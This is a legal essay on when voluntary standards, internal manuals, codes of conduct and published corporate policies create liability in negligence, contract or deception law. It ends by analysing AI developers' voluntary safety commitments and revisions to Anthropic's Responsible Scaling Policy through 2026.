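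Britain takes a less drastic approach with its Highway Code, which contains rules and advice for road users. Some of the rules restate offences in other legislation, but much of the rest is only guidance. Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to observe the Code is not in itself an offence, but a party to any proceedings may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability". The 2024 guide *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* explains that neither ignoring nor following the Code settles whether a motorcyclist was negligent.

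The Court of Appeal applied earlier versions of this rule in two cases. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), another car hit a driver who was not wearing his seat belt. The Code advised wearing one, but the law did not yet require it. The court reduced his damages by a fifth because a belt would have prevented most of his injuries. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a car hit a woman who was walking in the road at night because there was snow and slush on the pavement. The driver argued that she had ignored the Code's advice to pedestrians. The court refused to reduce her damages and warned against treating a breach of the Code like a breach of a statute.

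A British judge could probably have considered the Code even without section 38(7), just as the Illinois court considered accreditation standards. The section settles that the Code is admissible, but the judge still decides whether the advice was worth following in the circumstances.

### A company's own rules

The hospital in *Darling* had written the bylaws for itself, unlike the other documents. Some courts refuse to let juries hear about such internal rules. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court reasoned that if a company's private rules fixed its duty to others, companies that wrote more cautious rules would be worse off. Virginia's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983).

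Suppose reasonable care requires a supermarket to check its floors every 30 minutes. One supermarket's manual requires a check every 15 minutes and another's every 30. In each, a customer slips on a spill 20 minutes after the last check. The two supermarkets have been equally careful, but if the manual sets the standard, only the first is liable. Its lawyers would presumably suggest relaxing the manual, and the floors might then be checked less often.

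Other courts admit internal rules because the rules can show that a company knew about a danger and thought a precaution practical. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a construction company's truck reversed into a police officer and killed him. The company's safety manual required trucks to have working reversing alarms, though no statute did, and the driver knew his alarm was missing. The company was tried for negligent vehicular homicide, and Massachusetts's highest court held that the jury could treat the violation of the manual as evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu cite the case to show that a company's departure from its own safety practice can count against it when the departure increases the risk.

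The Indiana Supreme Court took a middle course in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and the jury saw the store's manuals on dealing with spills. The trial judge told the jurors that breaches of the manuals tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of this instruction. Jurors could consider the manuals, but they had to decide what a reasonable shop would do, regardless of what Wal-Mart considered ordinary care. A company may set itself a stricter rule to please its customers or to encourage good habits among its staff.

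The instruction answers the objection in *Fonda* only if jurors follow it. A jury that hears "they broke their own rule" may find it hard to think about anything else. But excluding the manual can deprive a claimant of the best evidence of what the company knew. Asking why the company adopted the rule would help. The manual is evidence of the danger if the first supermarket chose 15 minutes because its accident records showed that most falls happened soon after a spill, but it is nearly irrelevant if the store only wanted shiny floors. Courts that worry about punishing high standards also tend to assume that companies write rules with lawsuits in mind, although many companies need the rules to train staff or satisfy insurers.

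Internal documents can also make an outside standard more relevant. In a case against Oshkosh Truck, the company disputed whether certain safety standards applied to it. But its own documents referred to those standards, which supported an inference that it had thought them relevant.

### Taking on a task that nobody required

In the cases above, the defendant already owed a duty of care, and the claimant used the company's rules to show that it had breached that duty. A claimant may instead argue that the duty exists only because the defendant chose to take on a protective task, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but the US Supreme Court held that once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working.

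The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) sets out the doctrine in two sections. Section 323 applies when someone undertakes services that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. If they perform carelessly, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or the victim relied on the undertaking. Section 324A extends this liability to third parties. For example, a safety inspector hired by a factory may be liable to an injured worker if the worker shows that the inspector's carelessness increased the risk, that the inspector had taken over a duty the factory owed to the worker, or that the worker or the factory relied on the inspection.

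Both sections are harder to use against a company that has only published a policy. The Restatement left open whether a promise is enough if the person who made it never starts to carry it out. Courts also usually judge whether the risk increased by comparing it with the risk if the defendant had done nothing. By that comparison, a company that announces a safety check and never performs it has not increased the risk, unless somebody relied on the announcement and gave up another form of protection.

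Syngenta started selling a genetically modified corn to American farmers before China approved it for import. China began rejecting American shipments in 2013, and farmers who had never planted Syngenta's seed sued over the fall in corn prices. They argued that Syngenta owed them a duty because it had voluntarily undertaken to follow an industry policy on launching new crops responsibly. In 2017 a federal judge in Kansas rejected this argument because the Restatement sections on voluntary undertakings cover only physical harm, and the farmers' loss was financial.

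The farmers' undertaking theory failed, but they still won on ordinary negligence, a claim that did not base Syngenta's duty on its adoption of the policy. The judge allowed the claim although negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses, and in June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers nearly $218 million. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims across the country.

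### Group policies and international guidelines

English courts have been more willing to treat what a company publishes as a possible basis for a duty of care. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued both the Zambian subsidiary that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. A parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's carelessness just because it owns the shares, so the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the villagers had an arguable case that Vedanta itself owed them a duty of care.

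Lord Briggs held that they did. The answer depended on how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the management of the mine. Issuing safety policies to the whole group might not be enough, but a parent could owe a duty if it also trained the subsidiary's staff and made sure they followed the policies. He added that a parent might be responsible if it claimed in published materials to supervise its subsidiaries in this way, even if it did not do so. Vedanta had published a report describing its oversight of environmental standards across the group. The case settled in 2021 without admission of liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta owed the duty.

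The Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021). Two Nigerian communities with more than 40,000 members blamed oil spills on a Shell subsidiary and sued the parent as well. A majority of the Court of Appeal had rejected the claim against the parent, partly because it saw Shell's group-wide standards as the sort that any multinational might issue. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that no general rule prevents group policies from creating a duty, and that judges should not try to settle how Shell was actually run before seeing its internal documents. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on preliminary questions of Nigerian law and left the parent's responsibility for a later trial.

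These decisions fit a little awkwardly with *Kleinwort Benson*, where a parent company was not bound by a statement of its policy to a bank. But the bank had asked for a guarantee and accepted something weaker, while the villagers had no chance to bargain with Vedanta, and the duty they claimed concerned physical harm, not an unpaid loan. The worry in *Fonda* also applies here, because a parent can give claimants less to quote by saying less about safety. Lord Briggs's approach reduces the advantage of saying less only where the parent actually supervises its subsidiaries, since claimants could then prove the supervision from internal documents.

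Dutch courts have gone further by using guidelines that the defendant did not write. In *Milieudefensie v Shell*, environmental groups and more than 17,000 individuals asked a court in The Hague to order Shell to cut its carbon emissions. Under the Dutch Civil Code, conduct can be unlawful if it violates an unwritten standard of proper social behaviour. The court used the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which do not legally bind companies, to help decide what that standard required. Shell had expressed support for the principles, but the court held that they were so widely accepted that they applied to companies with or without such support.

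In May 2021 the court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning its fuel, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those. Nobody could have sued Shell for breaching the Guiding Principles alone, and the 45 per cent figure came from climate science, not from the principles. Under the tests for conventions, the court therefore used the principles but did not enforce them. This distinction is thin when the law requires judges to apply society's unwritten standards.

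The Hague Court of Appeal cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, and it too relied on human rights and international guidelines. But it found insufficient scientific consensus on the percentage by which a particular company had to reduce the emissions from its products. It also doubted that an order would help the climate, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which someone else would then sell. The court saw no threatened breach in the emissions from Shell's own operations, because the company already planned to cut them by enough.

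Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. That court can correct legal errors but does not rehear the evidence, so the appeal court's findings about what climate science supports will be hard to overturn. In May 2025 the group announced a second case, challenging Shell's investment in new oil and gas fields, which the appeal court had suggested might conflict with the company's duty.

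## Public promises by companies as contracts and as advertising, 1980 to 2019

In most of the negligence cases, courts used a company's policy as evidence of what care was reasonable, without having to decide whether the company had promised to follow it. From 1980, some American courts began to treat such policies as promises, even when the company had written them alone and nobody had signed them. The claimants were mostly employees who had lost their jobs.

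### Employee handbooks

In the United States, an employer can generally dismiss a worker hired for no fixed period at any time and for any reason, unless a statute forbids the reason, as it does with race. Lawyers call this employment at will. When Charles Toussaint interviewed for a middle-management job at Blue Cross, a Michigan health insurer, he asked how secure it would be. He testified that the interviewer told him he would stay "as long as I did my job". The interviewer also gave him a personnel manual, under which Blue Cross released people "for just cause only". Blue Cross dismissed him after five years, and a jury awarded him nearly $73,000.

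Michigan's highest court upheld the award in *Toussaint v. Blue Cross*. Justice Levin (1980) thought the jury could find an express agreement in the conversation, but he also held that the manual could bind Blue Cross by itself. On his view, it could do so even if the two sides had never agreed that it would create rights, and even if the employee did not learn of it until after he was hired.

Levin reasoned that an employer that publishes policies gets a more cooperative and loyal workforce, because employees believe that the policies are official and apply to everybody. Because the employer created that belief for its own benefit, the situation is "instinct with an obligation", and the employer cannot ignore the policy on a whim. Business groups warned that large organisations would be afraid to issue policy statements. Levin answered that no employer had to promise job security, and that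 Blue Cross could have asked recruits to acknowledge that they served at the company's pleasure.

The same reasoning applied to employees' duties. An employer could dismiss someone for breaking a company rule, but if it enforced the rule selectively, the breach alone did not justify dismissal, because there was then "in practice no real rule".

According to the Michigan Bar Journal's *Toussaint v Blue Cross* (2009), Michigan was the first state to adopt this "implied contract" principle. New Jersey followed, using more conventional legal reasoning. Richard Woolley, an engineer at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, received its personnel manual about a month after he started work. In 1978 he reported on piping problems in a company building. Four weeks later his supervisors told him that a general manager had lost confidence in him, and asked him to resign. He refused, and the company fired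 him without following the manual's procedures for helping employees who performed badly.

In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc*, Chief Justice Wilentz (1985) held that a jury could treat the company's employment manual as an offer, which employees accepted by continuing to work when they were free to leave. An offer of £100 for walking to York is likewise accepted by doing the walk. Applied strictly, this reasoning would protect only employees who had read the manual and stayed because of it, so Wilentz presumed that all employees had relied on it.

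Hoffmann-La Roche argued that the manual only expressed its "philosophy". Wilentz thought any employee would understand company policy differently: "when superiors tell you 'it's company policy,' they mean business." Four years later, the English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument from Malaysia Mining about its policy of supporting a subsidiary. A difference between the claimants helps reconcile the two decisions. The bank had negotiated the document it relied on, while Woolley had no say in the manual, which was the best statement he had of his terms of employment.

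Hoffmann-La Roche had almost always followed its manual, even though it believed it had no legal duty to do so. The manual therefore looked much like a non-legal norm that the company accepted, at least until the company had a reason to depart from it.

### Disclaimers and changes of policy

Wilentz wrote that employers could avoid this result by putting a prominent statement in the manual that the company promised nothing and could dismiss anyone with or without good cause. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the disclaimer needs no particular words but must be straightforward and not confuse the reader. A New Jersey appeals court later applied the same test to a company's code of conduct, as Del Rossi describes in *Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers*.

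Blue Cross itself benefited from such a statement in *Longley v. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Michigan*. A former employee admitted having read in the handbook that the company could dismiss her at any time for any reason, and the trial judge held that she could not have expected anything else.

Wilentz described his requirement of a clear disclaimer as "basic honesty", and such a disclaimer does stop a company from misleading a careful reader. The requirement fits less well with Levin's reasoning. If employees remember 20 pages about fair treatment and forget one paragraph about dismissal at will, the employer still gets a more loyal workforce without taking on the obligation that was supposed to come with it.

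Employers also wanted to withdraw promises they had already made. Storer Broadcasting's 1980 policy digest provided for dismissal "for cause". In January 1981 the company issued a new version that made employment at will, and in March it dismissed Kenneth Bankey, a salesman it had employed for 13 years. A jury awarded him $55,000. A federal appeals court asked Michigan's Supreme Court whether an employer could make this change if it had never reserved the right to do so.

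In *In Re Certified Question*, Justice Griffin (1989) held that an employer could change a policy without renegotiating with each employee. He reasoned that people understand a "policy" to be something that can change, and that individual renegotiation would leave a company with different rules for different people. But the employer had to give reasonable notice to everyone affected, and should not quietly end a policy it had announced prominently. It also could not suspend the policy just to get rid of one person.

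Griffin based the employer's duty on the benefit that the employer received from the policy, not on an offer that workers had accepted. The duty ended when the employer gave up the policy and the benefit with it. Justice Boyle agreed with the outcome but thought that the obligation was not contractual. On her view, the Michigan court came close to enforcing a non-legal norm directly. An employee could get a remedy because the company had broken its own policy, and the policy determined what the company should have done. But the company could still repeal the rule, a power that a party to an ordinary contract does not have.

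By then most American jurisdictions enforced employee handbooks in some circumstances, though they disagreed about why. Missouri's highest court had refused to enforce them.

### The Wal-Mart supplier code

Unlike employees covered by a company handbook, the workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* had no relationship with the company that wrote the rules. They worked in factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart. Since 1992 Wal-Mart's supply contracts had included a code, "Standards for Suppliers", that required factories to follow local law and industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Wal-Mart reserved the right to inspect factories and to cancel its orders with any supplier that broke the code.

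The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke its standards. They said that only 8 per cent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, that managers coached workers on what to tell the auditors, and that inspectors were pressed to write favourable reports. They also alleged that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines made it impossible for factories to comply. A trial judge dismissed the claim before hearing any evidence, and in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* Judge Gould (2009) of the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, even though the court had to assume that the allegations were true.

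The workers mainly argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who can sue on a promise in it if the parties intended to give them a right to performance. They cited Wal-Mart's statement that it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor the standards. Gould read this as reserving a right to inspect, not as a promise to do so, because the sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection" and the contract imposed consequences only on suppliers. The suppliers had promised Wal-Mart decent conditions, but the workers could not sue Wal-Mart on that promise because a beneficiary must sue whoever made it.

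The remaining theories failed too:

- *Employment.* The workers argued that Wal-Mart was their joint employer. Gould held that an employer needs day-to-day control over the work, and that setting prices, deadlines and quality requirements is what any large buyer does.
- *Negligence.* The workers put this claim in four ways, and each required Wal-Mart to owe them a duty. The supply contracts created none, and Wal-Mart did not control the factories closely enough to have one. Gould also rejected the argument that Wal-Mart had voluntarily undertaken to protect the workers, because it had inspected factories only to find out whether suppliers were keeping their contracts.
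- *Unjust enrichment.* The workers wanted the profits that Wal-Mart had made from their mistreatment. Gould thought that the connection between a factory's employee and a retailer that bought its goods was too remote.

Gould's reading of the inspection clause is open to question. Most people would read "will undertake affirmative measures" as a commitment, regardless of the heading above it, and it is in the future tense, which the English court found missing from Malaysia Mining's letter. A London court might also have been less willing to dismiss the negligence claim, since Lord Briggs said in *Vedanta* that a parent company could owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries. But that case concerned a mine that Vedanta owned, and Wal-Mart did not own these factories.

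Wal-Mart's supplier code was legally binding, but only between Wal-Mart and its suppliers. Wal-Mart could have cancelled a factory's orders for using child labour, but the children working there had no legal right to make it do so.

### A privacy policy that nobody had read

Northwest Airlines had contracts with its passengers, but they could not enforce the statements it had published about their data. Northwest had assured customers on its website that it would give hotels, car rental agencies and other third parties "only the relevant information" needed to arrange a trip. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the airline gave NASA three months of passenger records for research on airport security. The records included names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries.

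Passengers sued Northwest Airlines when the transfer became public in 2004. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim that June. *The value of privacy policies* reproduces two of his reasons. The policy's wording let Northwest decide what was "relevant", and the passengers had not alleged that they read the policy, which they would have had to do to accept it as an offer. Samson, in *Edwin Dyer, et al. v. Northwest Airlines Corp., et al*, notes that the judge also relied on the usual rule that general statements of policy are not contractual.

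A judge in North Dakota reached the same result that September in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (Hovland, 2004), and added that the passengers had not shown any financial loss. Having to show such a loss may be the hardest obstacle for most privacy claims, since contract damages compensate people for what a breach cost them. NASA's possession of an itinerary had not cost anyone money.

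The requirement to have read the policy is harder to defend. Wilentz had presumed that all of Hoffmann-La Roche's employees relied on its manual, including those who had never opened it, although a manual that governs somebody's livelihood is arguably different from a privacy policy that is incidental to buying a ticket. Companies also routinely hold customers to terms that the customers have not read. One reader who commented on *The value of privacy policies* said that he would accept the ruling if the same rule applied to websites' terms of use.

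Other courts have disagreed with the Minnesota judge. *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case about a similar transfer by JetBlue, another airline. The court assumed that the privacy policy was a valid contract, although no passenger claimed to have read it. The passengers still lost because they could not prove contract damages. Delta later adopted the employers' solution and expressly stated in its privacy policy that the policy was not a contract. A California court relied on that statement in ruling for Delta, according to *Do We Have a Contract?* by FBT Gibbons.

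### Deception without a contract

The law on deception avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on whether anyone accepted an offer. The main American statute is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. Unfairness is a separate charge that requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

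The first internet privacy case under section 5 was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages. Its application form asked for optional details such as income, education and marital status, and GeoCities told applicants that it would not release these details without their permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities passed them to outside marketers. GeoCities denied this but settled in 1998, agreeing to post a clear notice of what it collected and who received it.

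Over the next few years, the FTC brought cases in which a company's conduct contradicted its statements less directly. In 2001 Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, sent an email to 669 people who had signed up for reminders about their medication, and accidentally showed every recipient's address to all the others. The FTC argued that by promising confidentiality Lilly had implied that it took reasonable precautions, and that it had not properly trained or supervised the employee responsible. In 2002 the FTC challenged Microsoft's claims about the security of a sign-in service, even though it had found no security breach. Both companies settled.

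Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that these settlements had come to work like judge-made law. Hardly any of the cases had reached a court, but companies' lawyers studied the complaints and consent orders as they would precedents. Solove and Hartzog also disputed the common view that the FTC merely held companies to their own words. In their account, the agency had gradually drawn on industry norms and consumers' expectations to decide what a vague phrase like "reasonable security" required, and had arrived at some minimum standards for all companies. Common practice therefore influenced the law here, much as it does in negligence.

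A settlement with the FTC is weaker evidence of the law than a judgment, because a company may accept a doubtful interpretation when fighting it would cost more. But a company that settles takes on legal duties. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Without the order, the FTC could not have obtained a civil penalty merely for a broken privacy promise.

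Individuals cannot sue under section 5, so they depend on the FTC, which may decline to act or may interpret a company's words in the company's favour. The FTC has no authority over airlines, but the Department of Transportation enforces a statute modelled on section 5. Northwest's passengers could not use Minnesota's law on deceptive practices, because the judge held that federal airline deregulation law overrode it. A campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to the Department instead, but the Department interpreted Northwest's words in the airline's favour.

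The Department of Transportation's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2004) accepted that the law on deception binds airlines to what they tell customers, even without a contract. But it read Northwest's policy closely. Northwest had written that it did not "sell" customers' details, which left it free to give them away. It had also told customers that they were in "complete control" of their travel planning and, in a separate sentence, that this included controlling the use of their information. The Department did not read this as a promise of complete control over the information. It added that an airline could not lawfully promise to keep records from the government, since regulators could demand them, and that there was no evidence of harm. The Department's *Order Affirming Dismissal of Complaint* (2005) confirmed the decision after the group that had complained asked for a review.

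This is a surprisingly literal way to apply a statute about misleading people. The FTC considers the impression a reasonable customer would get, and few customers would have noticed the distinction between selling information and giving it away. In September 2003, Northwest's spokesman had also told a newspaper, "We do not provide that type of information to anyone." Northwest explained that the spokesman had not known about the disclosure to NASA. His ignorance would not have been a defence under section 5. Northwest had a better argument that passengers who flew in 2001 could not have relied on an interview given two years later.

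### Nike and California's Unfair Competition Law

In California, private citizens can bring a case of this kind. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, as well as misleading advertising. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a claimant can rely on a breach of almost any other law. A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. A private claimant cannot recover damages under the statute, but can ask a court to stop the practice and make the company return money it took.

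In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of buying shoes from Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated their workers. In press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletics directors, Nike said that its code of conduct protected workers from abuse and that factories paid them in line with local law. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these statements were false.

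Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and that the American constitution protected them. Courts allow governments to ban false commercial speech, such as advertising, but they protect political argument much more strongly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because a business had made them to an audience that included likely customers, and they were factual claims about its own operations that would help it sell shoes. The majority thought Nike was well placed to check facts about its own suppliers. The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics could exaggerate freely, while Nike risked liability for an honest mistake.

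No court decided whether the statements were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling, and Nike settled by giving $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group. While the case continued, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. The risk of liability discouraged disclosure, much as the judges in *Fonda* had feared it would discourage cautious rules.

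Kasky could not bring the same lawsuit today. In 2004 California's voters amended the statute to let private plaintiffs sue only if they had lost money or property because of the practice. A customer who bought shoes because she believed Nike's statements about its factories might still qualify.

### Codes of conduct in European law

European Union law deals with broken codes explicitly. Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices towards consumers, describes a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no law imposes and that businesses undertake to follow. Under article 6(2)(b), breaking a commitment in such a code is a misleading practice if three conditions hold:

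1. The commitment is firm, not aspirational, and somebody can verify whether the business has kept it.
2. The business has indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it.
3. The breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that he or she would not otherwise have taken.

A business that falsely claims to have signed a code acts unfairly in every case, without any need to prove the effect on consumers.

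The definition seems to have been written for industry codes, but the directive also recognises that a single business can be responsible for a code, so a company's own rules might count. However, a company that signed a code but never mentioned it to consumers could break it without infringing this article, because the law protects consumers' decisions and the code matters when the company uses it to influence them.

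### Puffery

The requirement that a commitment be firm corresponds to the most common defence in American cases, which is that the statement was puffery. Puffery is language too vague or aspirational for the law to treat as a factual claim or a promise. The idea is much older than these statutes. In the English case of *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company advertised £100 for anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza, and later called the offer a "mere puff". The Court of Appeal disagreed, largely because the company had also announced that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious.

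Companies' codes of ethics usually contain nothing so definite. The health insurer Cigna bought a business that sold government-funded Medicare plans. In its code of ethics and annual reports, Cigna wrote about the importance of integrity and about its procedures for complying with regulations. In 2016 the regulator found serious failures and temporarily barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in those plans. Its share price fell, and shareholders sued for securities fraud, which requires a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important.

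In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of an investor claim that rested on Cigna's statements about compliance. Judge Cabranes called the claim "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and wrote that such banal statements "do not invite reasonable reliance". An investor learns very little from reading that a company values integrity, because companies say so whether or not it is true.

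Companies then tried to turn this into a general immunity for codes of conduct. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* reports that a judge rejected Signet Jewelers' attempt and held that *Singh* had set no automatic rule. Signet's code said that it made employment decisions solely on merit. Shareholders alleged that senior managers had demanded sex from women in return for promotion. If that was true, the code's statement was not vague, because it was a factual claim that the managers' conduct contradicted. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen note that Signet settled for $240 million.

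The puffery defense gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A firm promise in a code of ethics could make a company liable, but investors and customers are also more likely to believe it.

### Breaking a promise and misdescribing what one does

Contract law and the law on deception deal with separate wrongs, though one sentence can lead to both. Suppose the AI company in the invented example meant what it wrote about safeguard S but changed its mind a year later. It broke a promise, but it had described its plans accurately when it published the sentence. If a customer's contract included the promise, the company's earlier honesty would be no defence.

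That honesty would matter more in a deception case, but only until the managers decided to release the model early. If they left the sentence on the website for another month, customers who signed up in that month received a false account of the company's plans. If the managers had never meant to wait for the safeguard, the sentence was misleading from the start, because a promise also tells people what the speaker intends.

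A company can also misdescribe its conduct without promising anything. If it wrote "we test every model for danger D" while skipping the tests, it would mislead its customers the day it wrote the sentence. On the English reading, Malaysia Mining's letter contained neither a promise nor a false description, so the bank had no claim of either kind.

The remedies also differ. A company that breaks a contract must pay for the loss or, occasionally, do what it promised. If it has instead misdescribed its practices, it can usually end the violation by correcting the description, although it may have to compensate people it has already misled. The AI company could replace its pledge with "we may release high-risk models before safeguard S is ready", and future customers could no longer complain of deception, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

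The distinction is harder to see in privacy cases, because people hand over information relying on a promise about what will happen to it later. Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers that it would never share their details with a third party. When it failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued it for deception. Toysmart may well have meant to keep the promise when it made it, and correcting the website would not have helped the families already on the list. The dispute ended when a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, which gave those customers roughly what Toysmart had promised them.

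Toysmart's customers could benefit from its promise because the company had made it to them and about them. Wal-Mart's public statements about its suppliers concerned factory workers but were addressed to shoppers. A shopper who proved the statements false might recover the price of a shirt under California's statute, but the worker who made the shirt had no claim under contract law or the law on deception.

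## Voluntary AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026: what kind of rule they are

The promises in the earlier cases mostly concerned jobs, customers' data and factory conditions. Since 2023, AI developers have made public promises, often at a government's request, about dangers to people who may never use their products. A judge deciding what legal effect such a promise has would start with its wording.

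### What the companies signed

In July 2023 the White House published eight commitments by seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies agreed to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

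Parts of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sound like law. The introduction states that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release. But the document calls the commitments voluntary and "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so a reasonable reader could hardly think they were already legally binding. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers the same issues. An English court that followed *Kleinwort Benson* might read that statement as a description of the companies' plans in July 2023.

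The commitments vary in precision. One can check whether a company gives access to model weights only to employees who need it for their jobs, but it is much harder to check whether the company has kept its promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else on the market in July 2023. Read literally, this wording let a company release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without red-teaming it. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

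In May 2024, 16 organisations, including China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung, made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explains how the organisation would keep risks below them. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains a firm promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

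However, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The signatories also said their approaches "may evolve" and promised to explain any changes publicly. A company that wanted to release a risky model could therefore raise its threshold and publish its reasons.

President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it created no legally binding rules. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that it left later legislation open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI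 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". An English court would probably treat a "morally binding" agreement much as the courts treated the agreement in which Rose and Frank and its suppliers "honourably" pledged themselves.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The ninth version took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

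Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. Other revisions relaxed the policy. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, eight days before announcing that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic said the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not warrant protection against the insiders it had excluded. That may be right, but a rule constrains a company less if the company can amend it the week before it applies.

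The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, the policy had included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

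The current version contains promises of several strengths:

| Wording | Subject | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| "will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | A promise about future conduct, although "specifics may change" |
| "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | What Anthropic does if it is clearly ahead of its competitors | A promise that lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
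| "aim to subject Risk Reports to review" | Outside experts | An aspiration, which becomes a promise at one of the higher thresholds |
| "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Anthropic's published safety roadmap | A disclaimer |
| "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Recommendations for the industry | A refusal to promise |

Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' overall safety if every competitor with a comparably capable model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is arguably when the public would most want such a promise. It does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover.

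These conditions started to matter in November 2026. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The old policy required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place when it crossed a threshold. Under the current one, Anthropic has promised a list of security projects, tests and reports, and has to delay only in the circumstances described above.

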